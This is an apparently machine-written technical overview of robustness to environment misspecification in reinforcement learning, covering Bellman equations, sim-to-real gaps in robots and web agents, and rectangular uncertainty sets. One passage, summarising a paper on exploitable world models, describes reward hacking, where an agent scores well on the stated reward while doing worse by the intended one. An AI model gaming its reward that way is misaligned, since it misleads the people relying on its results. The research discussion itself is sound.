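# Robustness to Environment Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning: Rectangularity Assumptions and Their Limits

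## Environment misspecification and why it is a safety question

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a program that steers a drone, learns from experience which actions earn the most reward. Much of that experience usually comes from a physics simulator or a statistical model fitted to past records, rather than from the environment where the agent will work. Environment misspecification is a difference between the dynamics of that training model and the dynamics of the environment where the agent acts. For example, a drone that learned to fly in simulated still air may meet a crosswind. Robust reinforcement learning aims to train agents that still perform acceptably when such differences exist, and most of its theory builds on the Markov decision process (MDP).

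### Markov decision processes and the Bellman equation

An MDP describes a sequence of choices under uncertainty. Operations researchers developed the model around the 1950s for problems such as managing inventories. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent picks an action $a$, and the environment moves at random to a next state $s'$, yielding a numerical reward $r(s,a,s')$. The transition kernel $P$ is the set of probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for every state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

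A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. It may take account of everything observed so far, and it may randomise; a stationary policy depends only on the current state. The return of a policy is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, sets how quickly rewards lose weight with time. The value function $v(s)$ is the same expectation for an agent that starts in state $s$, and the return is the average of $v$ over the possible starting states. For the best policy, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

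$$v(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big].$$

In words, the value of a state is the reward from the best action now plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads.

Take a machine with two states, working and broken, and a discount factor of 0.8. While the machine works, the agent can run it fast for a reward of 12 per step or slowly for a reward of 8. Slow running never breaks it. Fast running breaks it with probability 0.1 at each step. A broken machine earns nothing, and at each step the repair succeeds with probability 0.25. Writing $W$ and $B$ for the values of the working and broken states, the Bellman equation becomes

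$$W=\max\{\,12+0.8(0.9W+0.1B),\;\; 8+0.8W\,\},\qquad B=0.8(0.25W+0.75B).$$

The equation for $B$ gives $B=W/2$. If fast running is best, then $W=12+0.76W$, so $W=50$ and $B=25$. Running slowly for one step and then following the best policy gives $8+0.8\times 50=48$, which is less than 50, so fast running is best. A computer can reach the same answer without algebra by starting from zero and repeatedly putting its current guesses into the right-hand side of the equations. The guesses for $W$ are 12, 20.64, 27.05 and so on, approaching 50, and each pass reduces the largest error to at most 0.8 of its previous size.

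*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves that, with finitely many states and actions, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, and that picking a maximising action in every state gives a stationary, deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. The equation for each state involves only the transition probabilities out of that state. None of these properties is guaranteed when the transition probabilities are themselves uncertain.

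### The nominal model and how it goes wrong

An agent optimises against a nominal model, which *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) identifies with the transition kernel of the training environment. The model may be a simulator or, as *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) adds, factory-set approximations. Suppose that the machine, when run fast, breaks down with probability 0.1 in the nominal model but 0.5 in reality. The agent runs it fast, which is optimal under the nominal model, and expects a return of 50 from the working state but gets 30. Running it slowly would have returned 40. With breakdown probability $p$, fast running returns $12/(0.2+0.4p)$, so it beats slow running only when $p$ is below 0.25.

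The effect of a wrong kernel also depends on the policy. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference between a given policy's returns in the two. Running fast has a performance gap of 20. Running slowly has none, because that policy never takes the action that the wrong number in the model describes. A policy can therefore transfer well from an imperfect simulator. But a policy with a small performance gap can still be bad, since a robot that achieves nothing in either environment has a gap of zero.

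Some misspecification occurs because the simulator's equations have the right form but engineers entered the wrong friction, mass or inertia, often because these quantities are hard to measure. A robot arm may then overshoot its target. Omitted dynamics are harder to repair, since no setting of the existing parameters will fix them. Aljalbout and colleagues note that most robot simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid, whereas real links bend and vibrate under load. Simulators also rarely model the battery. Its voltage drops under heavy load, which lowers the torque the motors can deliver just when the robot accelerates hardest, and the size of the drop depends on the cell's temperature and age. If the model's state leaves out the battery's condition, the next state depends on history that the model doesn't track, so the error goes beyond wrong probabilities.

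Estimation error arises even when the form of the model is right. With finite data, the natural method is to set each transition probability to its observed frequency. Ten steps of fast running with one breakdown give an estimate of 0.1, but the standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.003 to 0.445, which includes values at which fast running is a mistake. A hundred steps with ten breakdowns narrow the interval to roughly 0.05 to 0.18, which excludes those values. In larger problems the return depends on the kernel in a more complicated way, because the probability of a sequence of moves is a product of transition probabilities. Grand-Clément warns that a policy that does well under the estimated kernel need not do well under others, even close ones.

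*Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that, for every state and action, the nominal and true distributions differ by at most $\tau$, measured as the sum of the absolute errors in the probabilities. (For the machine above, $\tau=|0.9-0.5|+|0.1-0.5|=0.8$.) Statistical inequalities bound $\tau$ with high probability when the kernel is estimated from independent observations of the real system, but $\tau$ is generally unknown when the kernel comes from an inaccurate simulator. This difference matters for safety claims because someone has to decide how large an error to guard against.

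The environment can also drift after training ends. Joints wear and motors heat up, so a kernel that was once accurate can become inaccurate. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes change between training and deployment from change during operation. It also separates new situations from changed dynamics. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule keep creating new situations without changing the dynamics, but replacing that rule with random moves does change them. By the same reasoning, an agent that reaches states it seldom saw in training lacks experience there, a problem that misspecification may worsen but need not have caused.

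### Robustness as a floor on the return

In ordinary speech a robust system is one that copes. The formal property is narrower. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be a set of kernels, each describing an environment the agent might face. A policy $\pi$ is robust at level $c$ over $\mathcal{P}$ if

$$R(\pi,P)\ge c\quad\text{for every }P\in\mathcal{P}.$$

The set $\mathcal{P}$ is the uncertainty set, and a policy's robust return is the highest level that its expected return meets in every environment in $\mathcal{P}$. Robust planning looks for the policy with the highest robust return, which is the max-min objective. Because rewards are bounded, every policy is robust at some level, possibly a very low one, so a claim of robustness must state both the set and the level. A single environment in $\mathcal{P}$ where the expected return falls below $c$ refutes a claim of robustness at level $c$. The level bounds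 only the expected return, so individual runs can fall below it. For example, fast running has an expected return of 50 under the nominal model, but if the machine breaks on the first step, the expected total falls to $12+0.8\times 25=32$.

Good average performance is a different property, and the two can recommend opposite policies. Suppose that nine machines in ten break with probability 0.1 when run fast, and that the tenth breaks with probability 0.5. The returns from the working state are then:

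| Policy | Return at breakdown probability 0.1 | Return at breakdown probability 0.5 | Average over machines | Robust return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always run fast | 50 | 30 | 48 | 30 |
| Always run slowly | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Someone who owns a thousand such machines and cares about total output should run them fast, but someone who owns one machine, and for whom a return of 30 means disaster, should run it slowly. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) describes a drone that faces a similar choice. In light wind it can safely take a short route past obstacles, but a longer detour gives it a high chance of completing the task in rougher weather too. The paper also defines the violation risk of a policy at level $c$ as the probability of drawing an environment in which its return falls below $c$. This measure lies between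 the average and the worst case. At level 40, fast running has a violation risk of 0.1 and slow running a risk of zero. Schnitzer and colleagues prefer this measure because guarding against every possible parameter value can be overly conservative, but using it requires sampling environments from the distribution the agent will face.

### Wrong rewards and corrupted observations

The floor is on reward, so it is only as useful as the reward function. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two sources of harm. If the designer has specified the wrong objective, maximising it leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. If the objective is right, the system may still act badly because it had too little data or its model could not represent the world well enough. Environment misspecification is a problem of the second kind, and robustness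 to it does not correct a wrong objective. *Physical AI* (2026) gives an example of a wrong objective in which a simulator counts a robot's attempt as a success when a part reaches the right depth in a fixture, although the part would not hold there in reality. To find an error in the dynamics, an engineer replays the same commands in simulation and on the hardware and compares the responses. To find an error in the objective, the engineer checks whether the episodes counted as successes in simulation are also successes physically.

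Corrupted observations are a separate problem. An ordinary MDP assumes that the agent sees the state. If a camera is mirrored, so that an obstacle on the left appears on the right, the obstacle still behaves as the kernel describes, but the policy fails because it responds to the wrong state. Wibowo and colleagues split one step of interaction into five components that can change: the initial state, the observation mechanism, the way hardware and software carry out the policy, the transition dynamics and the reward mechanism. In published benchmarks and their own grid-world experiments, the ranking of methods varied with the component that changed, and no method was best throughout. Results about uncertain kernels should therefore be taken to cover only the transition dynamics.

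The borders between categories depend partly on how one defines the model. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, lists delays in observation and action as a separate category. But if "action" means the command the computer sends, a slow motor's response is part of the transition to the next state, and adding pending commands to the state includes the delay in the transition kernel.

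### From distributional shift to AI safety

Statisticians and control engineers worried about wrong models long before anyone spoke of AI safety. Amodei and colleagues helped make the problem part of AI safety research by including it among five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design. Their running example was a cleaning robot. It could damage an office by using harsh materials that had worked well on a factory floor, or try to wash a pet with soap because it had never seen one. They also imagined an agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly but confidently concludes that a region is short of electricity. They worried less about the errors themselves than about errors going unnoticed, since a learned safety check may fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as the system it is supposed to check.

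They therefore wanted a system under changed conditions to perform well often and to recognize when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask for help. The floor defined above is stricter than the first requirement because it applies to every environment in the set, but it does not address the second. A policy can be robust at level $c$ and still have no way to detect that the environment is outside the set the guarantee covers.

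Safety researchers now apply the concern beyond robots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" for general-purpose AI models, in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict behaviour in real use and testing cannot anticipate every failure. Most of its evidence concerns language models and their users, without an explicit transition kernel, so the mathematics of robust MDPs does not transfer to it directly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is closer to the MDP setting. It distinguishes robustness under changed conditions from having an appropriate objective, and it lists transition dynamics, permissions and the behaviour of other actors among the things that may change around an interactive system. It also cautions against judging danger by the size of the change. A large error about an action the agent never takes may be harmless,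 while a small error in a rare but consequential case can matter a great deal even when average performance looks stable.

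## How policies trained in a simulator fail in deployment

A small error in a model can greatly reduce a policy's return in deployment for two reasons. The error's effects accumulate over the many steps of a task, and optimising against the model tends to produce a policy whose return the model overestimates.

### How errors compound

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the difference between the returns of one fixed policy under two kernels, $P$ and $\hat P$. Error is measured in total variation distance, which is half of the sum $\tau$ used earlier and equals the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Using a breakdown probability of 0.1 instead of 0.5 is an error of 0.4. A row of the kernel is the next-state distribution for one state and action. The lemma assumes that every row of $\hat P$ lies within $e$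 of the same row of $P$. It also assumes that rewards depend only on the current state and action and lie between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Let $V$ and $\hat V$ be the value functions of a stationary policy $\pi$ under the two kernels. The immediate rewards are the same and cancel, which leaves

$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\gamma\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\hat V(s')+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big(V(s')-\hat V(s')\big)\Big].$$

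The first inner sum is the fresh error of a single step. Moving a share $e$ of probability between states whose values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$ changes the average value by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. The second inner sum is the error inherited from later steps, which cannot exceed $\Delta$, the largest difference between $V$ and $\hat V$ at any state. Therefore

$$\Delta\le\frac{\gamma e}{1-\gamma}+\gamma\Delta,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \Delta\le\frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

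With $\gamma=0.99$ and $e=0.01$, the bound is 99, while the largest possible return is 100. A policy that earns 100 in the simulator is therefore guaranteed a return of only 1 in reality.

This bound is too pessimistic by about a factor of two. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the recursion adds a fresh error at every step, even for probability that has already gone to the wrong state and cannot go astray again. After $t$ steps the two distributions over states still share at least $(1-e)^t$ of their probability. Summing over time on that basis gives

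$$\Delta\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)},$$

which is 49.7 for the same numbers. No smaller bound is possible. Take a state that pays 1 per step for ever under one kernel, but under the other has a 1 per cent chance per step of dropping into a state that pays nothing. The returns are 100 and 50.3.

The lemma compares one policy in two environments. An agent that picks the best policy in the model faces a second risk, because the return of the policy it should have picked may be too low in the model. Lobel and Parr show that the agent's return is below that of the truly best policy by at most twice the bound, or 99.5 here. The loss can be nearly that large. Suppose an agent must commit to one of two jobs. Job A pays 0.98 per step forever, but the model wrongly includes a 1 per cent chance per step that the job ends, so its value in the model is 49.2 instead of 98. Job B pays nothing,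 but the model wrongly includes a 1 per cent chance per step of promotion to a permanent post that pays 1 per step, so its value in the model is 49.7. The agent takes job B and earns nothing, though no row of the model is wrong by more than 0.01.

In many environments, errors compound less than in the worst case. For the machine that breaks with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1, the tight bound, scaled to rewards of up to 12, allows a difference of 37, but the actual difference is 20 because a broken machine can be repaired. How far errors compound depends largely on whether the agent can recover from them.

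### How optimisation selects for errors

The errors in the job example were arranged to do harm, but random errors also do harm when an agent chooses among many options. Suppose the machine has twenty fast settings, each of which earns 12 per step and has a true breakdown probability of 0.3. Every fast setting returns 37.5, less than the 40 from running slowly. An engineer tests each setting for ten steps and enters the observed breakdown frequencies in the model. These estimates are right on average, but each has a 38 per cent chance of falling below 0.25, the point below which fast running looks better than slow. With twenty settings, at least one estimate almost certainly falls below 0.25, and the agent picks the setting with the lowest estimate. There is a 96 per cent chance that this setting broke the machine at most once in its test, in which case the model predicts a return of at least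 50, when the true return is 37.5.

Longer tests would shrink the overstatement, and more settings to choose from would enlarge it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, traces this "optimizer's curse" to a simple inequality. For random scores $X_a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a X_a\big]\ \ge\ \max_a \mathbb{E}[X_a],$$

so the highest score tends to overstate what the best option is worth, even if each score is fair.

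A model can therefore pass the usual accuracy checks and still mislead an agent that optimises against it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) argues that standard diagnostics test average predictive accuracy, whereas optimisation is an adversarial search for the remaining errors, especially in situations that are rare in the data. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that a policy's predicted value can be far above its true value when the model fits its training data very well. Testing the chosen policy on data not used to choose it exposes the overestimate, but for a robot or a web agent that data must come from the real environment.

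*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a model can be imperfect enough to be practical but still safe to optimise against, and its answer is mostly no. The paper defines two kernels as exploitable if some policy is better than another under the first kernel but worse under the second. The machine's two kernels are exploitable, since fast running is better under one and slow running is better under the other. If policies may change their behaviour over time, any two kernels that do not order all policies identically are exploitable, except in the trivial case where one of them gives every policy the same return. The paper extends this result to large sets of stationary policies. It also proves that every case of model exploitation can be recast as reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the stated reward while doing worse by the intended one.

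The theorem proves that a misranked pair exists, but not that training will find it or that the loss will be large if it does. For a weaker notion of exploitation that tolerates small losses, the paper derives a "safe horizon", a planning horizon short enough to limit how much the model's errors compound and keep the resulting loss within a chosen limit.

### Measured gaps on robots

An experimenter has to run the same policy on the same task in simulation and on the real system to isolate the simulator's contribution. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) did this with a low-cost robot arm and a simulated copy of it. The tasks were to put objects in a bin, place an object next to another or between two others, and move an object in a given direction. Four of the five systems were neural networks fine-tuned only on simulated demonstrations. The fifth was an agent in which a language model, GPT-6.1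 Sol, wrote control code and used one of those networks, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping. Each system attempted 45 layouts in simulation and the same 45 on a real table, in a room that did not appear in the training data.

| System | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 of 45 (84%) | 29 of 45 (64%) |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 of 45 (67%) | 24 of 45 (53%) |
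| GR00T N1.7 | 25 of 45 (56%) | 11 of 45 (24%) |
| π0.5 | 22 of 45 (49%) | 8 of 45 (18%) |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 11 of 45 (24%) | 7 of 45 (16%) |

Every system did worse on the real arm than in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. In 57 pairs of attempts, the system succeeded in simulation and failed in reality, while the reverse happened in only 10. Some causes were ordinary parameter errors. The real bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it out of place more easily, and many of the larger objects were smaller in simulation than in reality. The five systems ranked in the same order in both settings, which makes the simulator useful for comparing them, though 45 attempts per system is limited evidence for this. Because the networks learned by imitating demonstrations rather than by maximising reward, the study is better evidence about the effects of a wrong simulator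 than about the effects of optimising against one.

A simulator can underestimate how well a policy will perform in reality. *Zero-HLM* (2026) compared two policies for a humanoid robot that walks and handles objects. The policy trained on simulated data succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts in simulation and 35 per cent in reality, while the policy trained on real data succeeded in 31 per cent in simulation and 40 per cent in reality. Each did better in the environment that supplied its training data, and the simulation results ranked the two in the wrong order. These differences are small, but *X2Real* (2026) reports a much larger one. A policy trained without simulated data put a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf in 70 per cent of real attempts and never in simulation. A high score in the training simulator may partly reflect a good fit to that simulator's peculiarities.

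### Why walking transfers more easily than handling objects

Some policies transfer from simulation to real robots with little trouble. The robotics company Figure's announcement *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a walking policy trained entirely in simulation that ran unchanged on ten humanoid robots. Figure varied the simulated robots' physical properties during training, a method called domain randomisation, and used a fast feedback loop to correct motor torque on the real robots. The announcement gives no trial counts or failure rates, so it shows that the policy transferred but not how reliably. *State-Dependent Objective Coordination for End-to-End Balance and Navigation* (2026) reports some measurements for a two-wheeled balancing robot, whose policy also transferred from simulation without changes. The real robot's tilt stayed within the range seen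 in the simulator.

Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, passes on an explanation from Brian Machado, who runs a robotics company, that "the floor doesn't do anything." The floor is easy to simulate because it stays put whatever the robot does. A hammer moves in the hand, and its motion depends on the forces and friction at every point of contact. A slightly wrong friction value can turn a firm grip into a slipping one, which produces a large error in the next state. Ropes, liquids and soft objects are even harder to simulate.

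A policy's ability to recover from failed attempts affects how well its success in simulation predicts its success in reality. In X2Real, the correlation between the two success rates was 0.96 across general handling tasks (1 is a perfect linear relation), but it fell to 0.74 when three precision tasks were included. On the general tasks, the policy could make up for the mismatch between simulation and reality by retrying, but on the precision tasks a failed attempt set it back too far for retrying to help.

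One remedy is to have a separate controller, rather than the learned policy, work out contact forces. In *Where to Touch, How to Contact* (2026), a policy trained by reinforcement learning chose where a robot should touch an object, and a controller that continually replans from a physical model calculated the forces. The policy transferred to hardware without retraining, although the experimenters adjusted a few of the controller's physical parameters, such as masses. The system had a 100 per cent success rate in pushing tasks with most objects, and 88 per cent in a harder repositioning task. A single network trained to do both jobs had a success rate of 35 per cent.

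Lee's contrast between walking and handling objects is therefore a matter of degree. *MolmoB0T* (2026) trained policies to pick up and place objects using simulation alone, then tested each in 120 real trials across four settings at two institutions. They did better than some policies trained on large collections of real demonstrations, and Hickok cites a success rate of 79.2 per cent. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) claims direct transfer for complex handling tasks across several kinds of robot, but it is a company's account of its own product. Simple grasping of rigid objects now transfers fairly often, but there is much less evidence of transfer for tasks in which the object bends, flows or has to fit exactly.

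### Language-model agents

Developers also train language-model agents in simulated environments, such as copies of websites, mock software tools and other language models that play the user. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026), a position paper, proposes analysing these environments with the same MDP and dividing the gap between simulation and deployment into differences in observations, actions, transitions and rewards. Researchers have measured this gap most often for websites.

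*WebFactory* (Fan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent by reinforcement learning on copies of ten sites, then tested it on 90 tasks on the live Amazon, Airbnb and Booking sites. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) trained its agent on recordings of real sites and thousands of invented ones, then tested it on unseen invented sites and three live-web benchmarks. Live tasks may simply be harder than simulated ones, so the fairest comparison includes the same model before training.

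| Agent | Success on simulated sites | Success on live sites |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, before training | 18.3% (operations), 15.7% (finding information) | 20.4% |
| Fan and colleagues, after training | 71.8% (operations), 67.3% (finding information) | 53.4% |
| Kar and colleagues, before training | 56.9% | 24.8% |
| Kar and colleagues, after training | 70.6% | 35.6% |

Kar and colleagues' agent scored half as well on live sites as on simulated ones, but so did the untrained model, which suggests that most of the drop came from the live tasks being harder. Training added 13.7 points on simulated sites and 10.8 on live ones, so about four-fifths of the gain carried over. In Fan and colleagues' study, the untrained model did slightly better on live sites, but the trained agent scored 14 to 18 points lower there, so training added more than 50 points on simulated sites and 33 on live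 ones. With only 90 live tasks, the exact share of the gain that carried over is uncertain, but some of what the agent learned evidently worked only on the simulated sites.

Policies trained on copies of websites can fail on the live web partly because the copies leave things out. Fan and colleagues removed logins and bot detection from theirs. In the experiments behind *WebHarbor* (2026), bot detection on live sites blocked about 38 per cent of the tasks in one widely used benchmark, and changes to websites had made 22 per cent of the tasks in another out of date. Copies also contain faults. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had four graduate students check sites that a coding agent had rebuilt. On average 90 per cent of the functions worked, but only 81 per cent of the search functions did. Similar average results can also hide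 differences between copies and real sites. *ShopGym* (2026) ran the same model on real online shops and on close copies, and found similar overall success rates, yet 26.8 per cent of matched runs ended differently. Chance would account for some of these, since two runs on the same site can also differ.

The evidence for software tools is indirect. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) replaced a simulated distance calculator with a commercial driving-distance service and retrained its agents. The agents showed the same weaknesses, including trouble handling errors and empty results, so the simulated tool did not cause those weaknesses. But these agents were both trained and tested on the real service, so the experiment does not measure what happens when an agent trained on a simulated tool is deployed with a real one.

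Lee argues that most office work has a large sim-to-real gap because people are almost impossible to simulate. That is an opinion about whole professions, but one study has measured the gap for customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, and had 31 language models play the same parts. The same customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers, who tended to be polite and to supply all the details at once. Instructing one simulator to behave more like the people in the study brought some of its habits closer to theirs but made its task outcomes less realistic. The agent had not trained with these simulators, so the gap reflects only the difference between real and simulated customers.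 Training an agent with such compliant customers could widen it.

Few studies have directly tested agents trained with simulated users on real ones. *UserRL* (2025) did so with five doctoral students in two guessing games, and the agents tended to do better with the students, who sometimes let hints slip, than with simulated users. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) instead varied the simulated users. A small model trained with users who gave complete information scored 82.3 per cent with such users and 72.9 per cent with users who left things out. When trained with users who left things out, it scored 84.1 per cent with those who gave complete information, so training on the harder case did not lower its score on the easier one. This has not been tested with people who leave things out of their own accord.

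## Planning for the worst environment in a set

### The max-min objective

Robust planning, as described earlier, looks for the policy with the highest robust return over the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$. Written out, this max-min objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi,P).$$

Grand-Clément describes this as a game between a planner and an adversary. The planner first picks a policy, which may react to everything the agent observes. The adversary, who knows the policy, then picks the kernel in $\mathcal{P}$ that gives the policy the lowest return. After both choices are made, chance determines the actions and the next states. The kernel stays fixed for the whole run. If the adversary could change it over time, the problem would be different.

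A policy's return under the worst kernel in the set is the lowest it can get under any of them. The adversary is a device for stating this guarantee, and using it does not require believing that such an opponent exists.

The order of the moves matters, as shown by a small example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024). An agent chooses once between actions $a$ and $b$, each of which leads to an outcome worth either 50 or 100. Action $a$ leads to the worse outcome with probability $x$, and action $b$ does so with probability $1-x$. The planner knows only that $x$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If the agent always chooses $a$, the adversary sets $x=0.9$ and the expected return is 55. If it always chooses $b$, the adversary sets $x=0.1$ and the expected return is again 55. But an agent that chooses by tossing a fair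 coin expects 75 whatever $x$ is, because the adversary knows about the coin but must set $x$ without knowing how it will land. An adversary who could see the chosen action before setting $x$ would reduce the expected return to 55.

The same example shows why planning for one pessimistic kernel is not enough. An agent that plans for $x=0.9$ chooses $b$, which returns only 55 if $x$ is actually 0.1. Each policy has its own worst kernel, so the minimum over kernels has to be taken inside the maximum over policies.

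### Evaluating a policy and finding the best one

Robust policy evaluation computes the inner minimum for a given policy, which is that policy's robust return. Robust policy optimisation searches for the policy with the highest robust return. In the machine example, evaluation gives the robust returns of 30 and 40 shown earlier, and optimisation selects slow running.

Evaluating a policy's robust return is enough to guarantee a lower bound on its return over the set, however the policy was produced, including by ordinary training in a simulator. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, point out that a low bound is also useful, since it may persuade people to gather more data or keep their current policy.

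Grand-Clément proves that every policy has a worst kernel if the set includes its boundary, and that an optimal robust policy always exists, though it may have to depend on the history. How hard either is to find depends largely on the shape of the set.

### Kinds of uncertainty set

A set couples states if the adversary's choice in one state restricts its choices in another. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are unknown probabilities for two actions in the same state, and $z$ is an unknown probability in a different state. If all three can vary independently within their intervals, the set is sa-rectangular, meaning that the adversary chooses independently for every state-action pair. If $y$ must equal $2x$ but $z$ is free, the set is s-rectangular, because it links actions within a state but does not link states. If $z$ must also equal $x$, the set couples the two states.

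The table gives the usual constructions. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) reviews most of them. Here $p$ is the true next-state distribution for one state and action, and $\hat p$ is the nominal one. The conditions in the first six rows apply separately to every state and action.

| Set | Condition | Couples states? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | $l(s')\le p(s')\le u(s')$ for every $s'$ | No |
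| L1 ball | $\sum_{s'}\lvert p(s')-\hat p(s')\rvert\le d$ | No |
| Total variation ball | $\tfrac12\sum_{s'}\lvert p(s')-\hat p(s')\rvert\le e$ | No |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball | $\sum_{s'}p(s')\ln\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')}\le t$ | No |
| Chi-square ball | $\sum_{s'}\frac{(p(s')-\hat p(s'))^2}{\hat p(s')}\le t$ | No |
| Wasserstein ball | $\min_{\Gamma}\sum_{x,y}c(x,y)\,\Gamma(x,y)\le w$ | No |
| Finite list | $P\in\{P_1,\dots,P_n\}$ | Usually |
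| Joint likelihood region | $\sum_{s,a,s'}n(s,a,s')\ln P(s'\mid s,a)\ge L-\kappa$ | Yes |
| Physical parameters | $P=P^{\theta}$ for some $\theta\in\Theta$ | Usually |

Intervals limit the error in each probability separately, while an L1 ball limits the total error in a distribution. In an L1 ball of radius $d$, the adversary produces the worst distribution by moving up to $d/2$ of the probability mass from the best next states to the worst one. The same set is a total variation ball of radius $d/2$.

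KL and chi-square balls measure errors relative to the estimate, so a change from 0.01 to 0.02 counts for more than a change from 0.50 to 0.51. If the machine never broke during its test, the estimated breakdown probability is zero, and a KL ball of any radius around that estimate contains only kernels in which the machine never breaks, so robust planning offers no protection against breakdowns. Swapping $p$ and $\hat p$ in the formula avoids this problem. The same radius can also give different protection depending on the type of ball. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) shows that the chi-square ball of radius $t$ lies inside the KL ball of radius $t$, which lies inside an L1 ball of radius $\sqrt{2t}$ (with natural logarithms).

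The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest value of $\sum_{x,y} \Gamma(x,y)\,c(x,y)$ over all ways of rearranging one into the other, where $\Gamma(x,y)$ is the probability moved from state $x$ to state $y$ and $c(x,y)$ is typically the distance between them. If a simulator places a drone ten centimetres from where it really ends up, the Wasserstein error is small, but the L1 error may be the largest possible because the two distributions may have no states in common. A Wasserstein ball can also include next states that never occurred in the data, but someone must supply a sensible distance between states.

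A finite list of kernels suits a robot that will work in one of several known buildings. It normally couples states, because the adversary must choose a whole kernel and cannot combine the corridors of one building with the doors of another. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) builds sets from mixtures of listed kernels, such as one kernel for each level of customer demand. These mixtures also couple states if the same weights apply in every state, but not if the adversary may pick new weights in each one.

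Physical parameters are often the natural choice in robotics. A simulator may have a million states but only two uncertain settings, say a mass between 1.0 and 1.2 kilograms and a friction coefficient between 0.4 and 0.6. The set then contains every kernel that the simulator can produce within those ranges. It couples states because the same friction applies everywhere: an adversary who makes one patch of floor slippery makes the rest slippery as well. (If each state had its own separate parameter, there would be no coupling.) Ou and Bi describe a convenient form from a 2013 paper by Wiesemann and colleagues, in which the probabilities depend linearly on the parameters:

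$$P^{\theta}(\cdot\mid s,a)=k_{sa}+K_{sa}\theta,$$

with $k_{sa}$ a known vector and $K_{sa}$ a known matrix. Mass and friction rarely enter a real simulator so simply. A set of this kind also leaves out whatever the simulator leaves out, such as the battery's falling voltage.

### Setting the size of a set from counts

Suppose a procedure builds a set from data, and the set contains the true kernel with probability at least $1-\delta$. Whenever it does, the true return of the robust policy is at least its robust return, so this lower bound also holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Calibrating the set means choosing its size so that the bound holds with this probability.

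Take the machine again, and suppose that it broke 10 times in 100 steps of fast running, while the other probabilities are known. Petrik and Russell give a standard radius for an L1 ball:

$$d=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{m\,2^{k}}{\delta}},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations for this state and action, $k$ is the number of possible next states and $m$ is the number of distributions that have to be right at once. With $n=100$, $k=2$, $m=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the radius is 0.296. The adversary can move half of that, which raises the breakdown probability from 0.1 to 0.248. The robust return of fast running is then 40.1, barely above the 40 from slow running.

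Iyengar calibrates a KL ball instead. For large samples, $2n$ times the KL divergence between the true and estimated distributions approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. The radius is therefore the 95 per cent quantile of that distribution divided by $2n$, or $3.84/200=0.0192$. With this radius, the breakdown probability can rise only to 0.164, and fast running has a robust return of 45.2.

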